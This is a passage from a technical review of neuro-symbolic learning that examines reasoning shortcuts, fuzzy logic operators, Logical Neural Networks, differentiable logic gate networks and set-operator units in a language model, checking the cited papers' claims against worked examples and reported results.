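The number of readings that fit the rule also grows when the training data leaves out some combinations of digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of shortcuts, describes a network that learns only from the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit. Adding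 the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways to change the reading that keep every rule true. In their example, four images show 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. No rule links the outer pair to the middle pair, so the network can swap the digits within either pair independently, or exchange the two pairs. If each image must have a different digit, eight readings fit. They state that fixing the second image as a 1 reduces the eight to four, but the correct number is two, because the third image must then be a 2 and only the outer pair can still swap.

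Checking for swaps can miss shortcuts, because a symmetry can also rotate three or more values. Suppose that three images show 0, 1 and 2, and that the rules require each digit to be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but reading the images as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 satisfies them all. Takemura and colleagues prove that a rule set that allows a swap always has shortcuts, but that one that allows no swaps can still have them.

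They also provide a program that searches for alternative readings and adds constraints until none is left, which takes at most one round per alternative. They prove that deciding whether a rule set has any shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every rule set. They also prove that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

### The same shortcuts under every t-norm

Changing the t-norm can't remove these solutions. All t-norms and t-conorms match classical logic at 0 and 1, so a crisp reading that satisfies the rules under one t-norm satisfies them under all. Marconato and colleagues use this to prove that logic tensor networks have the same crisp shortcuts as the probabilistic methods DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss.

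The operators can differ on readings that are not crisp. Suppose the rule is "at least one image is a 1" and a network gives both images the truth value 0.5, halfway between reading the pair as 10 and as 01. The rule is then true to degree 0.75 under the product, 0.5 under the maximum and 1 under Łukasiewicz. Training can still improve on this reading under the product or the maximum, but under Łukasiewicz the reading already satisfies the rule fully.

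The Łukasiewicz operators can add solutions that classical logic doesn't have. If every training pair contains exactly one 1, a network that outputs 0.5 for every image completely satisfies the rule "(A or B) and not (A and B)". The same outputs make the rule "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" completely false.

The choice of t-norm might still affect which of several crisp solutions training finds, but it can't in the example with two images. Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b leaves the truth value of "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" unchanged at every point, because it only exchanges the two halves of the "or". Reversing all of a network's outputs therefore leaves its loss unchanged and mirrors its gradients. If the last layer's starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, as they usually are, training reaches the swapped solution as often as the correct one, whatever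 the t-norm.

The question is open for less symmetric rules. Takemura and Inoue compared t-norms on the sums of two digits and found that the network recognized 91.7% of digits with the product, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with the minimum. But this task has no shortcuts when one network reads each image separately, so the differences reflect how well the network trains with each operator, not which meaning the operator leads it to learn.

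### Perfect sums, wrong digits

Marconato and colleagues measured how often networks learn shortcuts. They trained networks until 30 had nearly perfect scores on the training task, then compared each network's concepts with the true ones. On the three-image task, where 65,535 of the 65,536 solutions are shortcuts, all of the networks had learned a shortcut under all three methods. On the sums of two digits, shortcuts appeared in 100% of the logic tensor networks, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks and 82.9% of the networks trained with Semantic Loss. When the researchers made the networks process each input separately, the rate fell to zero on both tasks for every method. More examples would not have had this effect, because the training data already contained every combination.

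Processing the two images separately is less effective when training omits some digit combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd trains on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then swap even and odd digits and still get the sum right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. The table gives F1 scores on test images for networks that all process the two images separately.

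| Added to training | Logic tensor network: sums | Logic tensor network: digits | DeepProbLog: digits | Semantic Loss: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 76.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy term | 81.9 | 53.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Some digit labels | 98.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 21.5 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 97.9 | 38.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 98.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 61.5 |
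| Entropy and labels | 98.2 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 41.5 |
| All three | 98.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 47.2 |

The logic tensor network scores 98.1 on sums when it gets nearly every digit wrong and 98.2 when it gets nearly every digit right, so the two networks can't be told apart by their answers. Marconato and colleagues chose their training settings by the score on sums, which is common practice, but this doesn't help because that score doesn't penalize a shortcut.

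Reconstruction also requires the network to redraw the images from the digits it predicts. This discourages it from merging two digits into one, but a network that exchanges 4 and 5 can still redraw both perfectly. The entropy term rewards using all ten digits equally often, but doesn't determine which digit is which. Labels do provide that information, yet labels alone didn't help two of the three methods. A digit score of 0.2 means that the network got even the labelled digits wrong, so training probably got stuck rather than finding a shortcut consistent with the labels. Labels combined with the entropy term worked well for logic tensor networks and fairly well for DeepProbLog. With Semantic Loss, a separate network layer predicts the sums, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that this extra freedom is why the remedies helped less there.

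### Several tasks with the same concepts

Training a network on two tasks that use the same digits rules out readings of the digits that fit only one task. Marconato and colleagues tested this with three kinds of digit pair, training networks on the sums, the products or both. Logic tensor networks trained only on sums scored 67.4 on the task and 0.0 on the digits. Those trained only on products scored 98.1 on the task and 78.1 on the digits, but never recognized one of the digits correctly. Those trained on both scored 98.3 on the tasks and 98.3 on the digits. The two other methods scored 99.8 on the digits when trained on both.

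An added task removes a shortcut only if the shortcut gives wrong answers on that task. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the survey shows that adding the question "is the first digit larger?" still leaves shortcuts. Adding the products instead, as the survey recommends, also leaves one, contrary to its conclusion that only the correct reading then remains. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gets both the sum and the product right, because neither depends on the order of the digits. Adding both the products and the comparison would remove that shortcut, since the network would wrongly read the first digit of 4 + 5 as the larger one.

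### Driving scenes

Real tasks rarely offer a second set of answers or a clean way to separate the objects. Marconato and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images where a network must use 21 concepts, such as "road clear", to predict which of four actions are possible, such as stopping or turning left. They tested only DeepProbLog on this dataset, because it guarantees that the predictions obey the rules. The crisp shortcuts are the same for fuzzy operators.

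| Training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

A developer who chose the network with the best action score would reject both networks with good concept scores. The concept labels helped about as much as they could, since a network trained on them alone scored 60.3 on concepts. Part of the remaining error came from wrong labels. In many images, the concepts that permit a left turn were mislabeled, and the networks learned never to report those concepts.

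The survey reports that four approaches have been tried on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and entropy terms, and that none removed all the shortcuts.

### Adding rules one at a time

Takemura and Inoue also tested their method on MNIST-Half, which uses only the digits 0 to 4. The first version has four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Further versions add 0 + 2, and then 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each network classified correctly.

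| Sums in training | DeepProbLog | Logic tensor network | NeurASP | Takemura and Inoue's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first four | 0.2 | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| With 0 + 2 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 97.4 | 68.3 |
| With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

They conclude that their method and NeurASP make better use of additional rules, while fuzzy methods such as logic tensor networks keep satisfying the rules with wrong concepts. Their results support only part of this conclusion. A network must read 0 correctly to satisfy 0 + 0 = 0, and must then read 1 correctly to satisfy 0 + 1 = 1. These two digits make up 41% of the test images, so every solution that satisfies the first four rules scores at least 41%. NeurASP and the new method scored almost exactly 41%, which suggests that they learned a shortcut in every run. If one run in ten had found the correct reading, the average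 would have been about 47%.

The logic tensor network scored far too low to be using a shortcut. Its score matches that of a network that calls every image a 0, since zeros make up 19.1% of the test images, and that labelling breaks most of the rules. DeepProbLog, at 0.2%, is even further from satisfying them. Once the rules include 0 + 2 = 2, only the correct reading fits them, because the 2 determines both the 3 and the 4. The later versions therefore test whether training finds the only solution, not whether it avoids shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained logic tensor networks to near-perfect scores on a similar task, so Takemura and Inoue's short training runs may partly explain the poor results.

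In the example that Takemura and Inoue print, the network satisfies the constraint for a total of 5 only if it classifies the first image as a 2 and the second as a 3. If the experiments used constraints of this form, the new method in effect received labels for the digits.

MNIST-Half also shows why a check for shortcuts has to consider readings that merge digits. One shortcut reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. If the check requires a different digit for each kind of image, only the correct reading fits the first four rules, so the check finds no shortcut. Takemura and colleagues restrict most of their theory to such one-to-one readings, although their program can also search for readings that merge digits.

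### Ensembles that flag doubtful concepts

Where no remedy removes every shortcut, a network's predictions can at least be uncertain for the concepts that the rules leave open. With ordinary training, networks tend to make very confident predictions even for concepts they get wrong. The bears method trains an ensemble of five to ten networks to find different solutions. In the driving example, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse. Their averaged predictions are then uncertain for both concepts but confident for green lights, which all the networks label the same way. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, this works better than other standard ways of estimating uncertainty. It also reduces the amount of labelling needed, because people can label only the concepts on which the networks disagree.

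A single network with one truth value per predicate usually can't represent uncertainty between readings that both satisfy a rule. For the pair 10, the correct reading 10 and the swapped reading 01 both satisfy "exactly one is a 1". Averaging them gives each image the value 0.5, which makes the rule true only to degree 0.44 under the product. An overseer who uses an ensemble should therefore evaluate the rule inside each network and use the averaged truth values only to judge which predicates to trust. Disagreement between the networks is better evidence than agreement, since several networks can find the same shortcut.

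Another approach is to accept the learned concepts and rename them afterwards. In the first example, someone could show the network a few labelled images, notice that "is a 1" detects zeros and correct the name, which would make the label faithful. Renaming fails if the network has merged concepts, because no single name fits a predicate that responds to both 2s and 4s.

### When the intended meaning is guaranteed

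Whether shortcuts exist depends on the task, and some tasks provably have none. Defenders of logical labels can cite these proofs, but each proof depends on conditions that an overseer would have to check.

The simplest way to guarantee the correct reading is to label every concept in every possible combination and train the network until it fits those labels, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. With fewer labels, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misidentify the concepts in the others, unless it processes each object separately, so that what it learns about a digit in one pair carries over to other pairs. The survey also describes a method that needs fewer labels, which compares each input with a few labelled examples of each concept. If the concepts form separate clusters inside the network, one labelled example per concept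 reduces the number of crisp shortcuts as much as full labelling does.

A second guarantee needs no concept labels. It applies when one network reads each of k objects separately and the rule gives different answers for k copies of one value and k copies of any other. Sums meet the second condition because 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 differ, but "exactly one is a 1" does not, because 00 and 11 have the same answer. According to the survey, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved this guarantee in a 2023 paper. For the two-image case, suppose a fraction p of all images are 3s that the network reads as 5s. If training combines images at random, both images in a pair are misread 3s with probability p², and the network then gives 10 instead of 6, so the error rate on sums is at least p².

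The error on concepts can therefore be much larger than the error on answers. In this example, a network that gets 1% of sums wrong could misread 10% of the images. With k objects, the bound on the concept error is proportional to the k-th root of the answer error, so it weakens quickly as rules involve more objects. The argument also requires pairs of identical digits in training, so it doesn't bound the concept error on a restricted set of pairs such as MNIST-EvenOdd.

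A third result covers readings that aren't crisp. If there are no crisp shortcuts, a network with a perfect score has learned the correct concepts, provided that each input determines its concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and mixing two readings with different answers never makes any answer completely true. The survey states that fuzzy operators built from t-norms and t-conorms meet the last condition, but the Łukasiewicz "or" doesn't. Mixing "both are true" with "both are false" in equal parts gives A and B the value 0.5 each, which makes "A or B" completely true. The product and the maximum meet the condition.

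All of these guarantees assume that the rules are correct and fixed in advance. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) studies networks that also learn the rules, and these can get both the concepts and the connective wrong. In its example, a network must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. The network can map every odd digit to 1 and every even digit to 0, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, although the network neither recognizes individual digits nor adds them. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1.

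## Neurons built as logic gates: weights, thresholds and rounding

A rule in the loss acts on the network only during training, but other designs make the connective a permanent neuron. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) builds a network from human-written formulas, with one neuron for each connective and one for each basic statement. Training adjusts the weights on the connections, and constraints on those weights are meant to keep the neurons' labels accurate. In logic gate networks, training chooses the connective, and a neuron gets its label only when rounding leaves it with a single gate.

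### A weighted "and"

A Logical Neural Network adapts the Łukasiewicz "and". It multiplies each operand's shortfall by a weight w and subtracts the results from a bias β instead of from 1:

and(x₁, ..., xₙ) = β − w₁(1 − x₁) − ... − wₙ(1 − xₙ), cut off at 0 and 1.

Negating the inputs and the output of "and" gives "or". If the bias and all the weights are 1, the result is the ordinary Łukasiewicz operator. With a bias of 1, giving a condition a weight of 3 has the same effect as writing it three times.

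The weights help the network fit data, but they can stop a unit from computing the connective it is labelled with. Suppose a unit labelled "A and B" has a bias of 1, a weight of 1 on A and a weight of 0.1 on B. When A is true and B is false, the unit outputs 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 even though "A and B" is false, so in practice it computes A.

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the remedy is to require 1 ≤ β ≤ the smallest weight. The lower bound on β makes the output 1 when every operand is true. The upper bound makes the output 0 when any operand is false, and a weight of 0.1 violates it because β must be at least 1.

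For other inputs, the designer chooses a threshold α between one half and 1. Values of at least α count as true and values of at most 1 − α count as false. Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, write the constraints on "and" as follows:

- β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α for every operand. If one operand is barely false and the others are fully true, the output is false.
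- β − (1 − α)(w₁ + ... + wₙ) ≥ α. If every operand is barely true, the output is true.

The weights can't be negative, so raising an input never lowers the output. These two extreme cases therefore cover all the others. The table compares three units for α = 0.9, and only the last one satisfies the constraints.

| Inputs | Bias and weights all 1 | Bias 1, weights 1 and 0.1 | Bias 1.2, both weights 1.25 |
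|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The ordinary Łukasiewicz operator fails in the third row, because two inputs that count as true give an output that doesn't. In the constrained unit, inputs that count as true or false always give an output that counts as true or false. Each output can then serve as an input to the next neuron, so the guarantee extends to formulas of any length. With the unweighted Łukasiewicz and product operators, small errors add up as a formula grows.

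Both constraints can hold only if the threshold α is high. The first requires each weight to be at least (β − 1 + α)/α, and the second requires the weights to total at most (β − α)/(1 − α). Since α is more than one half, β − α is smaller than β − 1 + α. With n operands, both constraints can therefore hold only if n/α < 1/(1 − α), so α must exceed n/(n + 1). That bound is 0.67 for two operands and 0.91 for ten, so ten operands at 0.85 can't all count as true, whatever the weights.

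The constraints guarantee nothing between 1 − α and α. Sen and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the network is free to fit the data there. But in this range, a reader can infer little more from the label "A and B" than that the output won't fall when A or B rises.

### Letting a weight fall to zero

The constraints also prevent any weight from reaching 0, so training can't discard an irrelevant operand. Riegel and colleagues mention slack variables as one solution. A slack variable is the amount by which the network may break a constraint, usually with a penalty in the loss. If the constraint for B has slack s, a false B guarantees only that the output is at most 1 − α + s.

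With true-or-false inputs and α = 1, the unit with weights 1 and 0.1 needs a slack of 0.9 for B, which equals its output when A is true and B is false. If the unit ignores B completely, the slack is 1 and the correct label is "A". An overseer should therefore read the slack together with the label, since a formula printed without the slack looks the same in either case.

Riegel and colleagues prefer another solution, which replaces the unit's straight slope with three straight pieces whose corners depend on the weights. They state that classical inputs then always give classical results, without any constraints. But under their formula, this holds only if the smallest weight is at least α times the largest, because the corner where "true" begins depends only on the largest weight. With weights 1 and 0.1 and α = 0.9, "A and B" is about 0.91 when A is true and B is false, so the original failure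 occurs again.

### Proofs, contradictions and learned rules

Each neuron in a Logical Neural Network holds a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean nothing is known, and a lower bound above the upper one signals a contradiction. Inference runs from a formula's parts to the formula and back, so if "A or B" is true and A is false, the network raises the lower bound of B. A "for all" statement takes the minimum truth value over objects, so it is false if it fails completely for even one object, which is not the case in logic tensor networks.

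Riegel and colleagues tested the network's reasoning on 102,707 facts about an invented university. It found every correct answer to 14 queries and gave no wrong ones. Of three established reasoning programs, one did equally well and the other two found 72% and 78% of the answers. The network also proved 25 common-sense theorems within seconds. The researchers had started with 937 problems but removed those that used functions or equality, which the network couldn't handle, leaving only these 25. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020) proves that inference in these networks can be sound and complete, meaning that it derives everything that follows from the premises and nothing else.

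In both tests, people supplied all the rules, so the results don't show whether labels stay true during training. A smaller experiment, on the smokers and friends from the logic tensor network example, included learning. Eight rules about the group produced 121 contradictions with the facts. Training removed them all, mostly by loosening the bounds on the rules, while the operand weights hardly moved from 1. In one version, the lower bound for "smokers get cancer" fell to 0.50, so the neuron kept its label even though the bounds now allowed the rule to be only half true.

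Sen and colleagues let the network learn which conditions to put into a rule. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid with obstacles, and the template for each move joined one condition about obstacles and one about the target with "and". After about 20 training grids the rules were almost perfect, while a system based on the product t-norm needed many more grids. Readers can easily check that the rule for going south is correct, since it gave a nonzero weight to only two conditions, that there was no obstacle to the south and that the target lay in that direction.

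They also reported the best results among rule-based methods at filling gaps in databases of facts. Those results tell us little about the constrained "and", because the unit that combined the evidence was a weighted sum over chains of facts, constrained only to have non-negative weights. The learned rules are still readable. One rule infers where a film was released from where a member of its crew got married. If the label is faithful, it shows that the prediction rests on a poor reason, which an overseer would want to know.

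### Choosing among sixteen gates

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) designed the networks in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* for speed rather than readability. Each neuron receives two values from the previous layer, through connections that are chosen at random before training and then stay fixed. Training adjusts only how each neuron weights the sixteen possible logic gates. In the last layer, each class has its own group of neurons, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

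The same neuron, with a weight of 0.6 on "and" and 0.4 on "or", outputs 0.4 during training and 0 after rounding when its inputs are 1 and 0. Because the inputs are crisp, the whole difference comes from discarding "or". Later layers can enlarge this difference. If the next neuron computes "or" on two such outputs, it gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64 during training and 0 after rounding.

The resulting loss in performance is called the discretization gap. Petersen and colleagues found that most neurons settle on one gate and that the gap on handwritten digits was below 0.1 percentage points. *Mind the Gap* measured it on several image collections, using networks with six layers of 64,000 neurons. The table gives accuracy on test images.

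| Images | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.33% | 98.16% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90.37% | 90.00% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 52.04% | 50.72% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 23.86% | 23.10% |

On the CIFAR-100 training images the gap was larger, about 3 percentage points, and deeper networks had larger gaps during training. In a twelve-layer network, 49.81% of the gates were what the paper calls "unused", meaning that the neuron's choice of gate was about as undecided after training as before. These neurons are still part of the circuit and may affect its answers. Rounding gives each one a definite label, but the chosen gate may have been only slightly ahead of the others.

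The function a neuron computes doesn't even determine its label. All sixteen gates are combinations of 1, A, B and A·B, so four coefficients are enough to specify the function that any mixture computes. A mixture of 0.6 "and" with 0.4 "or" equals 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2AB. A neuron with weights of 0.4 on the gate "A", 0.4 on the gate "B" and 0.2 on "and" computes the same function, but it rounds to "A" or "B" instead of "and". Two neurons can therefore behave identically throughout training and end up with different labels.

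In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trace both the rounding errors and the vanishing gradients of deep networks to this way of storing the choice of gate. Their replacement needs a quarter of the parameters and converges in 8.5 times fewer training steps.

### Training with the gap in view

*Mind the Gap* keeps the sixteen scores but adds Gumbel noise to them at every training step. The neuron then uses only the gate with the highest noisy score. In the example, it computes "and" 60% of the time and "or" 40% of the time, so for inputs of 1 and 0 the next layer receives 0 or 1 instead of 0.4. Picking a single gate provides no gradient, so the program calculates one as if the neuron had used a smooth mixture. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the gap by 98%, made training 4.5 times faster and left no undecided gates.

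The paper's explanation is that the noise smooths the loss. On average, it adds a penalty of approximately π²/(12τ²) times the sum of the loss's second derivatives, where τ is a temperature that controls how evenly the smooth mixture spreads its weight. This steers training toward flat regions, where replacing a mixture with a single gate changes the loss very little. The approximation is accurate only at high temperatures, but training was fastest at τ = 0.25, so this penalty can't be the full explanation. Adding the noise while keeping the mixtures also reduced the gap, but by less than using one gate at a time.

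Closing the gap doesn't guarantee that rounding has picked the best gates. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* proves that rounding can pick badly even when every neuron puts almost all its weight on one gate. For example, suppose 1,000 neurons each have a weight of 0.99 on "always 0" and 0.01 on "always 1", and the network adds up their outputs. During training the total is 10. Rounding turns every neuron into "always 0", and the total becomes 0. If 10 was the right total, a circuit with ten "always 1" gates would be correct. Real logic gate networks also end with a sum over thousands of neurons, where many tiny errors in the same direction could matter.

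The paper then measured how the loss changes when one neuron is rounded and the rest stay soft. The degree to which the neuron was undecided was a poor predictor of this effect, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and the type of network. A better predictor was the change in the neuron's output multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. This product had correlations between 0.58 and 0.99 for the gate that the neuron already favoured.

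Choosing whichever gate had the best predicted effect proved unreliable. The prediction assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is least accurate for large changes in the neuron's output, and the gates with the best scores were often those that changed the output most. When the researchers chose gates on one half of the validation images and tested them on the other half, their apparent advantage over the favoured gates disappeared.

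They ended up using the prediction to decide when to fix each neuron to its favoured gate, while the rest of the network continued to train. On CIFAR-10, one of their smaller networks reached 66.3% accuracy this way, compared with 64.6% when they did all the rounding at the end. Fixing every gate at once partway through training gave 66.4%. Choosing when to fix each neuron therefore seems to matter less than letting the network train with its final gates in place.

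### True labels on a circuit too large to read

After rounding, every value in the circuit is exactly 0 or 1, and every neuron implements one of sixteen truth tables. A label such as "A and not B" then completely describes the gate's computation, because there are no intermediate values where it could fail, and the choice of t-norm no longer matters. The first layer's operands also have exact meanings, such as "this pixel is bright".

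Even so, someone who reads every label may learn very little. The MNIST network in *Mind the Gap* has 384,000 gates, which would take more than four days to read at one per second. Each gate in the sixth layer computes a formula of up to 63 gates over as many as 2⁶ = 64 pixels. Each digit has 6,400 of these formulas, and the exact reason the network answers 7 is only that more formulas were true for 7 than for any other digit.

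The random wiring makes this worse. A gate may combine two pixels from opposite corners of the image, because the connections are fixed before training. Unlike strokes and loops, most of these combinations probably have no name. Petersen and colleagues also looked at which gates a four-layer CIFAR-10 network had learned. In its middle layers, many gates pass on or negate one input. In the last layer, the most common gates are "exactly one of A and B" and its negation. With either gate, whether A counts for or against the class depends on B. For "exactly one of A and B", A counts for the class when B is false and against it when B is true.

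An exact circuit is still useful because an overseer can flip any gate and compute the effect without approximation. A small circuit may also be readable from end to end. Petersen and colleagues reached 97.7% accuracy with only 72 gates on one of the MONK's problems, a set of artificial classification puzzles.

### Small networks that turn into formulas

Some researchers have changed the design to make the final formula shorter or its operands easier to name. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes one such design, Yue and Jha's differentiable logic network, which also learns which neurons to connect and which thresholds to use when turning measurements into true-or-false inputs. In a medical task, an operand could then be "blood pressure above 140", with the 140 learned in training. Once the network is rounded, its rules match it perfectly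 because they are the network itself. Any loss of accuracy happens earlier, during the rounding.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) rounds the weights of ordinary-looking neurons instead of choosing among gates. A neuron is exactly a Łukasiewicz "and" or "or" of its inputs, some of them negated, if every weight is −1, 0 or 1, the output is cut off at 0 and 1, and the bias has the right integer value. The bias must be 1 − p for "and", where p is the number of positive weights, and must equal the number of negative weights for "or". The label "and" or "or" then holds for every input from 0 to 1, whereas the label of a Logical Neural Network neuron is reliable only outside the middle range.

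Training rarely produced a network made entirely of such neurons. Leandro tried three ways of pushing weights to whole numbers on six small datasets, with ten runs for each. Two of the methods reached whole numbers every time, but they usually left neurons whose weights and bias matched neither connective, and a program then had to search for the closest formula. Leandro scores closeness as e^(−m), where m is the mean absolute error. This makes poor matches look better than they are, because the error can't exceed 1 and so the score can't fall below 0.37. In a test with a known target formula, one method's average score of 0.71 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.34.

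Leandro reports only one formula that needed no such approximation, "not (body shape or jacket colour)". It comes from the third MONK's problem, which has noisy training data, and its accuracy was 97.2%, compared with an average of 71.4% over the ten runs. Each input in this dataset stands for one particular shape or colour, but the printed formula doesn't specify which, so its operands are unclear even though its connectives are exact. Leandro attributes the remaining errors to noise. However, a decision-tree program got 100% on the same problem in the comparison by Petersen and colleagues, so the formula probably misses part of the true rule.

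A second formula, for heart disease, uses five of 22 features and has a reported accuracy of 85.0%. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with Leandro's main results, in which all ten runs of the same method scored 60.0%, about what a network would get by giving every patient the same answer.

Leandro also proves that adding a layer's input to its output, a common way to make deep networks trainable, creates neurons that compute exactly "and" or "or", whatever the layer's weights. The proof covers only the connective, and one of the operands is the layer's output, which may have no readable formula.

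*Predicate Neuron* (Konstantoulas, Loi and Sgarbas, 2026) describes a neuron that can replace units in ordinary networks, including the kind used for language models. A single number, θ, selects its operation: the product "and" below 0.25, "or" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "exactly one" from 0.75 upwards. In hard mode, the neuron performs only the selected operation, so the label read from θ is accurate. In soft mode, it mixes all three. With θ = 0.3 and a mixing temperature of 0.1, the label is "or", but inputs of 1 and 0 give about 0.63 instead of 1. Konstantoulas and colleagues recommend soft mode early in training, before the neuron's operation has settled, and describe hard mode as more stable.

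They also use 0 in an unusual way, to mean that a statement's truth is unknown. A 1 still means that the statement is true, and a separate input has to represent "not A". This changes how a reader should interpret the labels. If A is 1 and B is 0, the "exactly one" operation outputs 1, as if B were known to be false. If B then turns out to be true, the output falls to 0. The arithmetic matches the label in both cases, but the inputs didn't justify the first output, because B was still unknown.

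## Fuzzy logic units inside a language model

In a logic gate network for images, the first operands are pixels, so their meaning is clear, but a language model has no such starting point. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin built fuzzy connectives into a language model without any hand-written rules or named predicates. The design fixed only the arithmetic of the set-operator units, and training on ordinary text did not require the network to use their logic.

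### The set-operator layer

In most language models, feed-forward layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the token, applies an activation function, scales a learned vector by the result, and adds it to the token's representation. The usual activation function in this model is GELU, a smooth curve that stays near 0 for negative sums and approaches the sum for large positive ones.

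Oskin replaced a quarter of the hidden units in each layer with set-operator units, which come in pairs. A pair computes two operands from the token's representation x:

A = σ(a·x) and B = σ(b·x)

Here a and b are lists of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid. One unit outputs A·B and the other outputs A·(1 − B). If u and v are the vectors that the two units write, the pair adds this to the token's representation:

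A·B·u + A·(1 − B)·v = A·[B·u + (1 − B)·v]

A therefore determines how strongly the pair writes, and B determines the mixture of u and v. If u and v are equal, B cancels out and the pair writes A·u, even if B is a crisp, meaningful predicate.

A pair has two lists of weights for reading and two for writing, the same as two ordinary units, so the replacement doesn't change the size of the model. The model has 125 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 2,304 GELU units and 384 pairs. The vectors u and v start at zero, so the network at first behaves like a slightly narrower ordinary model, and the pairs contribute only if training moves u and v away from zero.

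### Equal on text, worse on grammar

Oskin trained this model and an ordinary one of the same size for two passes over about nine billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. After the first pass, perplexity was 19.11 with set-operator units and 19.00 without them. After the second, it was 18.36 with them and 18.32 without.

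Each design had only one training run. For *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin trained eight ordinary models with the same settings but different random starts. The five that trained successfully had perplexities from 19.00 to 19.65, so chance could easily explain the differences between the two designs.

The set-operator model did worse on BLiMP, which uses 67 sets of sentence pairs to test whether a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. It scored 78.8% against 80.7% after the first pass, and 79.0% against 82.3% after the second. Some of the largest losses involved words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question nearby ("She hasn't ever left", not "She has ever left"). A built-in "not" therefore gave no general advantage on the grammar of negation, although the model gained 23 percentage points on one set of this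 kind.

Oskin attributes the loss to how the pairs use their weights. Since A·B + A·(1 − B) = A, the two outputs of a pair amount to one independent feature, A, and one product. Two GELU units provide two independent features for the same number of weights, and independent features are probably more useful for grammar than products.

### A task that rewards multiplication

Products should help with computing parity, which is 1 if a list of bits has an odd number of 1s and 0 if the number is even. If we write each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1, the product of the list is −1 when the parity is 1 and 1 when the parity is 0.

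Oskin trained small stacks of feed-forward layers, without attention and with only one type of unit in each, and recorded the longest list on which each stack reached 75% accuracy.

| Type of unit | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 6 bits | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Product of two unbounded sums | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Product of two sigmoids, without "not" | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
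| Set-operator | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The set-operator units have their clearest advantage in a single layer, where they reached eight bits at width 16, while a GELU layer of width 256 reached six. Multiplying bounded operands accounts for one of the two extra bits, because the sigmoid products without a "not" reached seven. With three layers, all four types of unit did equally well.

A network built from sums can compute the parity of N bits with N threshold units. The first unit responds to at least one 1, the second to at least two, and so on, and the output alternately adds and subtracts their responses. Three 1s then give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 0. The paper is therefore wrong to explain the result by stating that such networks need exponentially many threshold units. The probe measures how easily training finds a solution with each type of unit, not which types can represent one.

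### A correct formula with one working operand

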